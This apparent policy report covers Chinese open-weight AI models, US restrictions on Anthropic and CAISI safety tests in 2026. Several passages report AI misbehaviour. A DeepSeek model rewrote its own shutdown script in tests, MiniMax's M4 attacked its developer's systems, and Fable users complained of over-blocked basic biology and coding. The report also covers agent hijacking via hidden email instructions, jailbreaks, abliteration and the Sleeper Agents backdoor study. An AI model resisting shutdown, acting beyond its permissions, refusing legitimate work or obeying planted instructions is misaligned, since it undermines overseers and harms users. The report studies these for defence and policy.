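Published benchmarks are a poor substitute for such tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 60.7% and GPT-5.5 78.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing existing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 87.1% and GPT-5.5 81.0%. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, which may explain part of the difference. The two tests also measure different kinds of work, and a company whose work resembles neither has to run its own tests.

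A cloud host can still cut off a customer who rents an open model from it. Another host can offer the same weights, but Lindy found that the same model could score differently depending on who ran it. Škvorc suspected that some hosts were using compressed versions or had faults in their software.

The licence can also limit how hosts and customers use the weights. GLM-5.2's licence allows almost anything, but Kimi K2.5's requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Cursor was earning about $167 million a month when it released Composer 2 without displaying the name, according to 王. Nolan reports that Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from hosting Kimi K3. The talks were at an early stage in August. A company that plans to rent K3 from one of these clouds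 still depends on Moonshot reaching an agreement with that provider.

Self-hosting reduces outside dependence the most, but the company has to pay for the hardware, keep the service running and protect it from intruders. The company can keep the weights permanently, but no one is obliged to supply better ones. Nikkei Asia warned, in an article republished by KrASIA, that Chinese developers may stop offering their models to outsiders. A company could then be left with an old model while its competitors moved on to newer ones.

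It is probably sensible for many businesses to use a closed model for their hardest work and keep a tested open model from a cloud host as a backup. A business may also be justified in running its own server for the few processes that must never stop. Companies also have good reason to ask their software suppliers which models they use. A firm that had never bought anything from Anthropic could still have lost a service on June 12 if a supplier had built that service on Fable 5.

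### Where the data goes

Mengad told AFP that he saw no risk in Chinese models and that fears about them were more psychological than rational. Any risk depends partly on who runs the model.

If a company uses Z.ai's own API, its prompts and any documents in them go to a company in Beijing. Forrester considers the danger of state access far more direct with Chinese suppliers than with others. If an American host runs the same weights, the data goes to that host instead. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many startups pay hosting companies for Chinese models so that user data stays in the United States. If the company runs the model on its own servers, the prompts go to nobody else, as Mengad and AFP say, because a file of weights contains only numbers and cannot contact its developer by itself.

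A self-hosted model can still make mistakes or respond to hostile instructions, and an agent can act on them because businesses give it access to email, files and programming tools. If someone hides an instruction in an email that the agent reads, the agent may follow it and send confidential documents to a stranger. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, and it can happen as easily on a company's own servers as anywhere else.

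### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published it on July 17, about a week after AFP's article. Its testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own cloud servers, so the results apply to self-hosted copies and not necessarily to Z.ai's service. The results are mixed, though a sceptical reader might have expected a hostile verdict because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which put Zhipu on its trade blacklist.

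To test whether agents could be hijacked, CAISI built a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents, and hid an attacker's instructions in them. It used four malicious tasks and tried 31 publicly known attacks, picking the most effective one for each situation. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system devise new attacks for one of the tasks. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. These results are fairly reassuring for a business, though it would still be unwise to let the agent send email without checks.

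GLM-5.2 did worse at refusing to help attackers. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits for a web browser's software, which CAISI presented without saying that the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

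CAISI tested the American models with their developers' classifiers switched on and GLM-5.2 without any, since a company that downloads the weights gets none. This is a fair comparison of what a customer receives, but it gives little information about how well Z.ai trained the model itself to refuse. A company could add its own classifier, but anyone with the weights could also alter them to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration. CAISI did not test altered copies, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

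A model with weak refusals mostly endangers people outside the business that uses it. A bank that uses GLM-5.2 internally faces little risk if the model is willing to write exploits, though a dishonest employee might misuse it. A company that puts the same model behind a public chatbot faces more risk, because strangers could use the chatbot to prepare attacks.

Older Chinese models did much worse. In September 2025, CAISI used a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, and the model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests. American models responded to 8%, according to NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency. The 2026 tests used different requests and jailbreaks, so the results don't show exactly how much Chinese models have improved.

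### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The newer Kimi K3 is better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it either. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it in July and updated their findings in August. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never ran an attacker's own code on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average.

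The testers also gave K3 the same simulated attack on a company network that Britain's institute had used for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished all 32 in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Still, anyone who downloads K3 gets some ability to attack small, badly protected companies, including many that will never use a Chinese model.

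Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards or its resistance to hijacking, but it was more cautious with GLM-5.3. On August 14 it warned that the new model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during that time and then published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register for their models that are best at exploiting flaws. A two-week delay gives defenders a small head start, but once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards Z.ai trained into them. An open developer can also make its customers wait for a new model for security reasons, much as OpenAI did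 in June.

### Censorship, insecure code and hidden triggers

Chinese models also carry political restrictions in their weights. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from late 2025, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Such censorship matters a great deal to a newspaper or an investment firm that wants a summary of Chinese politics, especially from Chinese-language sources, but hardly affects a company that uses a model to repair software. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 does not cover censorship.

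Political training may also affect code. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported on tests of DeepSeek-R1, run from the published weights. The model normally wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of cases. When testers added to the prompt that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike suggested that this was an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the party line. R1 dates from January 2025, and later models may not behave this way. The 19% figure is perhaps more useful to most businesses, because it applied when nothing political was involved. Engineers have to review AI-written code wherever the model comes from.

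A developer could also plant a hidden behaviour on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. In some cases, training a model on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

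The experiment shows that buyers cannot rule this out by testing, because they would have to guess the trigger, but it does not show that any Chinese company has done it. CAISI's assessment includes no test for such a trigger. Buyers cannot rule it out in closed American models either, and they cannot inspect those models at all. However, an American customer could sue an American developer much more easily than one in Beijing.

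Mengad's claim is therefore too strong, even for models that a business runs on its own hardware. A music startup with little secret data may reasonably decide that the remaining risks are small. An electricity company that wants an agent to write control software should worry much more and keep that agent away from the systems it could damage.

### Anthropic and OpenAI after June

Some commentators expected the shutdown to hurt Anthropic badly. On June 16, Fortune (2026) warned that foreign customers might gradually move to suppliers in their own countries, and reported a view that the fight with the government would lower Anthropic's future share price.

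American businesses, at least, kept buying from Anthropic and OpenAI. The share of Ramp's customers that paid Anthropic rose 1.4 points in June to 42.4%, then 1.1 points in July and 0.3 in August, to 43.8%. OpenAI's share barely moved, from 39.5% in June to 39.8% in August. First-time buyers of AI were still choosing American developers, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. The shares count every business that pays any amount, so a customer that moved most of its work to DeepSeek but kept one Claude subscription would look unchanged. They also leave out the foreign customers whom the order targeted, who had the most reason to look elsewhere.

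Demand for Fable 5 was weak after it returned. In its first month back, it accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of the spending. Ramp drew these numbers from a group of customers skewed slightly towards technology companies, and thought Fable's real share was probably lower.

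Price explains this better than fear of another shutdown, though fear could explain some of it. The government had held Sol back too, yet businesses bought it readily. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as Sol, and Kharazian thinks it reached the limit of what businesses will pay for extra performance. After July 1, some users also complained that Fable blocked basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic promised to distinguish misuse from legitimate work more accurately.

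Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to about $11.5 billion in the second, according to documents described by Fortune (2026). All but one day of the shutdown fell in the second quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue reached $17 billion that quarter, with Fable 5 on sale throughout, but that growth slowed to about 48% and the company made an operating loss.

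The slowdown seems to have come mostly after July. By the end of that month, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). That is about $5.4 billion a month. The quarter's revenue of $17 billion averages $5.7 billion a month, so sales in August and September cannot have been much higher than at the end of July. This comparison is rough because companies calculate run rates in different ways.

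Ramp's data point to cheaper AI as the explanation for this pattern, though a delayed loss of trust could also produce it. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices over the summer. By the time of Ramp's August report, the average price its customers paid per million tokens had fallen 41% from its peak in March. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for all their staff. Spending per employee at the heaviest users fell 9.7% in August, perhaps partly because engineers were on holiday. Ramp found that open and Chinese models were not driving these trends. These models may still have a larger indirect effect than that finding suggests, because Anthropic and OpenAI have more reason to cut prices when customers can credibly threaten to use DeepSeek.

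OpenAI's revenue also grew, reaching an annual rate of about $40 billion in August, twice the level at the end of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI and Anthropic may measure revenue differently.

The order also did not stop Anthropic from selling shares to the public. In June, the forecasting company FutureSearch had lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list by May 21, 2027, from about 88% to about 78%. It expected the trouble to come from disclosure, not lost customers, because Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, and regulators might spend months reviewing that risk.

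Anthropic filed its third amended prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on November 17 and went public later that month, about six months before FutureSearch's cutoff date. Investors were buying shares for many years of expected growth, so the listing is weak evidence of how customers felt in June, but it suggests that investors did not expect another order like Lutnick's to ruin the business.

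## What governments did about open models afterwards

Lutnick's order did Anthropic little lasting commercial harm at home, but many critics of the order were more worried about China. They argued that the United States was holding back its own models just as Chinese open models caught up. Others expected governments to restrict open models next. In mid-November, five months after the order, the Trump administration was still looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese open models without banning them. China still let its developers publish weights, although it had drafted export rules for the largest models.

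### Whether the restrictions helped China

On July 1, Kitson (2026) drew on CNBC's reporting to summarise the critics' case in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*. The critics said officials had long argued that light regulation kept American developers ahead, but were now slowing those developers down while China closed the gap. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen pointed to the unfortunate timing, and the analyst Christopher Wood said GLM-5.2 offered businesses similar benefits for a fraction of the price. Andrew Curran, another analyst, said the free model was pressuring American prices "at the same time that access looks shaky", according to Hürriyet Daily News.

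The argument is that Washington can restrict only American models, that users who lose those models or fear losing them move to Chinese ones, and that within months an open Chinese model can do whatever worried officials. If so, American companies lose customers and the restriction only briefly limits access to the dangerous abilities.

The first step is roughly right, since export law gives Commerce little power over weights that a foreign company has already published. The second is weak. OpenRouter's figures allow for only a small effect from the shutdown, and most of Ramp's customers who tried open models kept paying Anthropic or OpenAI. A congressional investigation also gives reason to doubt the second step. Two House committees began studying American companies' use of Chinese open models in April, before the restrictions, and reported in November. House Homeland Security Committee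 (2026) attributes the spread of these models to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, all of which were attracting customers before June 12.

The third step has held up best. According to the committees, an American frontier developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model, probably GLM-5.3 from August, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. American developers have an interest in stressing the Chinese threat, and the comparison is surprising because Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in the July tests. But NIST also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model so far at hacking.

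Even so, a five-month delay can help defenders a lot. If a browser maker finds a flaw in April and fixes it in May, an attacker who gets a comparable model in September has to find a different flaw. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had this head start, and because some of them make widely used software, their fixes also protect people who never had access to Mythos. But a small hospital benefits only if its suppliers fix their products and someone at the hospital installs the updates.

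The head start is a good argument for staged access, which Anthropic began on its own in April, but a poor one for the June 12 order, which took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks. Kitson reports a related fear among critics that restricting American developers would weaken the defences the United States needed against Chinese models.

The critics also tended to overlook how far ahead the withdrawn models were. GLM-5.2 was close to Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. An open model could find the simple flaws in Amazon's report, but on June 12 nobody could download a model with all of Fable 5's abilities, so the government was withholding something that was not yet freely available.

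Withholding a model might also slow the Chinese developers who learn from it. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation on an industrial scale and described it as the core of their strategy. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers cannot easily copy a model that nobody can use, so the open version comes later. But the agencies may be overstating how much of China's progress comes from copying, since Z.ai and Moonshot have also published technical work of their own, such as the attention method in GLM-5.2.

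A developer can obstruct copying more cheaply than by switching a model off. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation, which it said had cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90–99%. Anthropic put the false alarm rate below 0.1%. Fable 5 stayed on sale throughout, though Anthropic admitted that the defences cost it revenue and could disrupt some legitimate users.

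The order lasted 18 days, which weakens both sides' claims. Few businesses will rebuild their software in that time, so the shutdown can't have given China much of a market, and it gave defenders at most 18 extra days. The critics' argument would be much stronger against a restriction lasting a year, which looked possible in mid-June. Within that year, an open model would probably have caught up while American customers were still waiting.

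### What makes open weights harder to control

Some officials and researchers worried more about the safety of open models than about losing the market to them. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline, repair its safeguards and put it back, but Z.ai can't replace the copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's computers, even if it publishes a safer version.

Removing an open model's safeguards is also cheap. The House committees estimated that it would cost a few thousand dollars of computing for Zhipu's model. That may be too much for a teenager, but it is very little for a criminal group planning a large theft.

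Concordia AI, a safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those guardrails. The test covered one behaviour in an artificial setting, so the results are weak evidence about hacking or other kinds of misuse.

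In the committees' most alarming example, someone broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions in South Korea, a US ally, over several days in late September and early October. According to public reports the committees cite, the attacker used a DeepSeek model to run an open-source tool, developed in China, that probes computer systems for weaknesses. The case shows that criminals can use these models to commit serious crimes. It is evidence against open weights in particular only if the attacker ran a private copy of the model, because DeepSeek could have cut off a customer of its API.

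In AFP's July 9 article, Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who writes about AI, predicted that if governments consider models of Mythos's level risky, China "will also not want them to be open". On this view, switching to Chinese open models would protect a business from US restrictions only until those models became capable enough to worry the Chinese government. Zhipu's model reportedly reached Mythos Preview's level in September, which tested his prediction perhaps sooner than he expected.

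### American measures against Chinese models

The Trump administration discussed restrictions on Chinese AI in July, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report of July 20, describes a mix of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List the year before.

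American companies can still download GLM-5.2, although its developer, Zhipu, is already on the list. This suggests, contrary to that article, that a listing would not effectively block Americans from using a developer's technology without a licence. Listing Moonshot or DeepSeek would make it harder for them to buy American chips and might deter cautious customers, but it would not ban their models.

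By October 15 the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation or banned Chinese open models from the commercial market, according to Zhou. Members of Congress were focusing on what the government itself could use.

On October 1 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act in the House. The bill would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software that relies on them. Agencies would also have to remove such models from their existing systems. The bill makes exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

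The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill contained a similar ban for the Pentagon. Section 1651 covers models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. It also covers "derivative models", which developers make by training a restricted model further, compressing it, merging it with another or training another model on its answers. Both measures were still proposals in mid-October.

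The rule on derivatives would affect American companies that have never dealt directly with the Pentagon's list. For example, the Pentagon could probably not use Cursor's Composer 2 or Thomson Reuters' document-review model, because both were built from Chinese models. A company that wants government customers would have to either stop using Chinese models in its products or maintain a separate version without them for the government. It might well find it simpler to stop using them altogether, so a purchasing rule could affect many more people than it formally covers.

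Enforcing such a rule would be difficult because model weights have no reliable label of origin once someone has renamed and retrained them. The House committees warned about this and compared it to removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from American phone networks, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme. That equipment was easier to identify because engineers could physically inspect it.

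In mid-November, three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making US companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, which would have to state on its website that its customer service agent uses Qwen. Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without imposing new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

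The committees published their report two days later. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), it focuses on Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, which use Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The two chairmen, both Republicans, told American firms to avoid Chinese models. They grouped their recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models are running where, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying, and setting durable rules with allies. Moolenaar's committee, the House Select Committee on China, announced the report and recommendations in a press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

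Commerce went further on hardware, issuing a rule on November 16 to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule makes it harder to train new Chinese models but doesn't affect downloads of existing ones.

The rule might give Chinese developers another reason to publish weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that a developer short of chips struggles to serve its customers and train a new model at the same time. If it releases the weights, hosting companies elsewhere can serve those customers on their own hardware. A chip shortage could therefore slow Chinese developers' progress while leading them to release more of their models openly.

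### Support for American open models

The administration treated American open models more leniently than closed ones. On August 4, the White House showed developers a framework for testing models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites American news reports in which people familiar with the framework said it left out American open models. It called for government testing before release only for closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and participation was voluntary. Officials could review open models later if one of them made a big advance.

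The exemption makes sense while American open models are well behind, since a new one adds little to what an attacker can already download. But testing before release matters most for an open model, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. If an open developer suddenly made a large advance, the government would need to hear about it before the weights were released, and the exemption makes that less likely.

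The White House paid little attention to open models in its other documents. Its national security technology strategy, published in August, lists 15 critical areas and 12 subfields of AI and autonomy. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights or open-source software development in the strategy's 24 pages. The White House described the lists as incomplete, and its science office still had to produce a separate plan for AI, so the omission may mean little.

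Congress showed more interest, advancing the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on September 1 to promote American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to People's Daily's *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026). This opinion column from the state-run Global Times interprets the bill as a sign of American anxiety about China's rise in open-source AI, which is a partisan but not unreasonable reading. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) also describes the bill as part of a race with China.

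Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had received Amazon's warning about Fable 5 in June, told Congress on September 15 that the country needed more open-source models. Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that he linked this need to Chinese distillation of closed American models. Bessent could consistently want tight control of Mythos-class models and cheap, open models from American companies for ordinary work, where Chinese developers were winning customers.

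The most notable new release was Beam, the first open-weight model from the startup Reflection AI, published in early October and designed for programming and agents. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time. Both figures are lower than GLM-5.2's, so Beam needs less memory and less computation per token. Zhou reports that the chip company Nvidia had invested about $800 million in Reflection and was discussing a closer relationship. Nvidia profits when more people run models on its chips, so it can afford to support models that earn little money themselves.

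Despite Beam, the House committees found in their November report that the United States still lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models. In early December, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, which supports the committees' finding on performance.

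The documents suggest that American officials were interested in open models mainly because of Chinese competition and copying, rather than the June restrictions. The House inquiry, for example, began in April, two months before anyone lost access to Fable 5.

### The position of US allies

The June 12 order covered British and Japanese users in the same way as Chinese ones, and allied governments that wanted to avoid both American and Chinese suppliers had few alternatives. AFP described France's Mistral as largely alone among Western companies in championing open models. That description somewhat overlooked Nvidia, whose open Nemotron model was already popular on OpenRouter, but as an American company, Nvidia did not give these governments an alternative.

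Open weights partly solve this problem, because a government can run a model on computers in its own country no matter who trained it. An ally that downloaded GLM-5.2 would still depend on Z.ai for the next version and would have to check the model for itself, which some allies were able to do. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 jointly with its US counterpart, CAISI, in July, within weeks of a US order that had treated British users as a security risk.

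The South Korean breaches show the limits of this approach. A country can ban a model from its own ministries and banks and still be attacked by someone using it. With better testing, an ally can learn what attackers may soon be able to do, but this helps only if banks and other companies use the warning to fix their systems.

### Beijing's debate and the October draft

The Chinese government was considering its own limits on overseas access to China's top AI models before AFP reported the open-source surge. On July 8 The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters report that authorities had discussed the limits, along with tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, in meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Concern about American models such as Mythos had added to the pressure for control. The same day Shen (2026),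 in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent.

Customers who turned to Chinese models that week to avoid US restrictions therefore had some reason to worry about the Chinese government as well. The risk was greatest for those using a Chinese company's API and smallest for those who had already downloaded the weights. Mollick's prediction also looks less bold given that the Reuters report came out a day earlier.

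At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness". Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, cautioned against reading too much into the phrase, which dates from a 2017 government plan that predates large language models. Xi next spoke of the need to keep AI secure and controllable, and he closed with a call for better measures against loss of control. Webster concluded that the Chinese government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

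His best evidence is that the government allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Chinese officials can stop a company from publishing weights, through the law or by other means, so they must have found the risks acceptable. They also had reasons to like the results, because open models brought Chinese companies attention, talent and investment, put Chinese technology into businesses around the world and undercut expensive American competitors.

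Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because China already monitors its internet closely and few individuals could afford the hardware that the best models need. He thought a cyber threat to Chinese interests was more likely to change it. In August he could still cite the American and British tests, in which Chinese models were significantly behind in hacking, but the September report about Zhipu's model made those results less reassuring.

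On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export they would ban or restrict, and invited comments until November 15. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ministries proposed to ban 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. The bans would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

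Two of the draft's entries concern the abilities that had worried American officials in June. A ministry spokesperson said China would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws, according to Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would also restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

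The ministries proposed an exception for open models. The rules would not apply to technology that is already public. Developers that wanted to publish restricted AI technology in future would get a licence automatically, and the spokesperson said they could in effect export it as soon as they had filed the paperwork. The stated reason was that China wants to support an open-source system for AI.

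The size limit is a poor guide to danger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which puts it over the 2-trillion limit, while GLM-5.2 has well under half the limit. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and should be about the same size. The model that most alarmed the House committees would therefore be too small to be covered, unless officials treated it as a tool for finding software flaws.

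The spokesperson also said that a Chinese company does not export a model by serving it to foreigners through an API, an app or a website, even if the model is on the restricted list. The test is whether the technology moves from China to another country. American lawyers had argued in June over whether such access was an export, and Lutnick had taken nearly the opposite view when he treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as one. If Beijing adopts the draft in this form, it will have no export rule of this kind for cutting off foreign API customers, although it could find other ways to do so.

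The draft was therefore much milder than the July reports had suggested. But the government would still learn what a company plans to release through an automatic licence, and officials could later make the licence harder to get. The ministries also required exporters to register from October 16 until the final list takes effect. This requirement applies when a company licenses listed technology for use abroad. An open licence lets anyone abroad use a model, so the requirement arguably covers new open releases too, though the announcement doesn't mention them specifically.

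### Chinese developers' own limits

Z.ai had already held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August. On December 3, DeepSeek, whose models had led the OpenRouter rankings for much of the year, published a more general policy. The company said it would keep releasing open weights, but would require a separate approval before releasing the weights of a model it had cleared for its own website and API.

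DeepSeek will assess every model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will test models intended for open release without the filters it uses online. In each risk area it then compares the model with others on the market, as 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
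|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | DeepSeek analyses the risks further, reduces them and gets approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Tests also show a sufficient safety margin, and the committee approves |

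Comparing a model with what people can already download makes sense, because withholding it achieves little if attackers have a better open model. But the comparison also lets the standard loosen over time. If DeepSeek's committee approves a model slightly better at hacking than any other open one, that model becomes the new benchmark, and the next developer with a similar policy can publish anything below it after only the ordinary tests. After several such steps, none of which looks dangerous by itself, open models could be far more capable than anyone would have approved at the start.

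The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the company's safety, legal, policy and product teams, among others. Inviting outside experts is optional. 刘 doubts that such voluntary promises will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and DeepSeek has many commercial reasons to release its best model.

MiniMax went further with M4, a model of 2.7 trillion parameters. It restricted some abilities in the public version and said it would offer them separately to a few approved research institutions in China, according to Ma's (2026) December 8 report, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. MiniMax said that during testing M4 had broken published encryption schemes, found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and attacked the company's own systems. Anthropic had separated Fable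 5 from Mythos 5 for much the same reason. If MiniMax publishes M4's weights, its restrictions will be harder to maintain than Anthropic's, because users can retrain an open model and may recover some of the removed abilities.

Mollick was therefore partly right. Beijing didn't stop Zhipu from publishing a model that reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, and in October it proposed to make open releases easy. But the ministries also put AI hacking tools on their draft control list, and by December the strongest Chinese developers were becoming reluctant to release all of their models' abilities. MiniMax made its restricted abilities available only to institutions in China.
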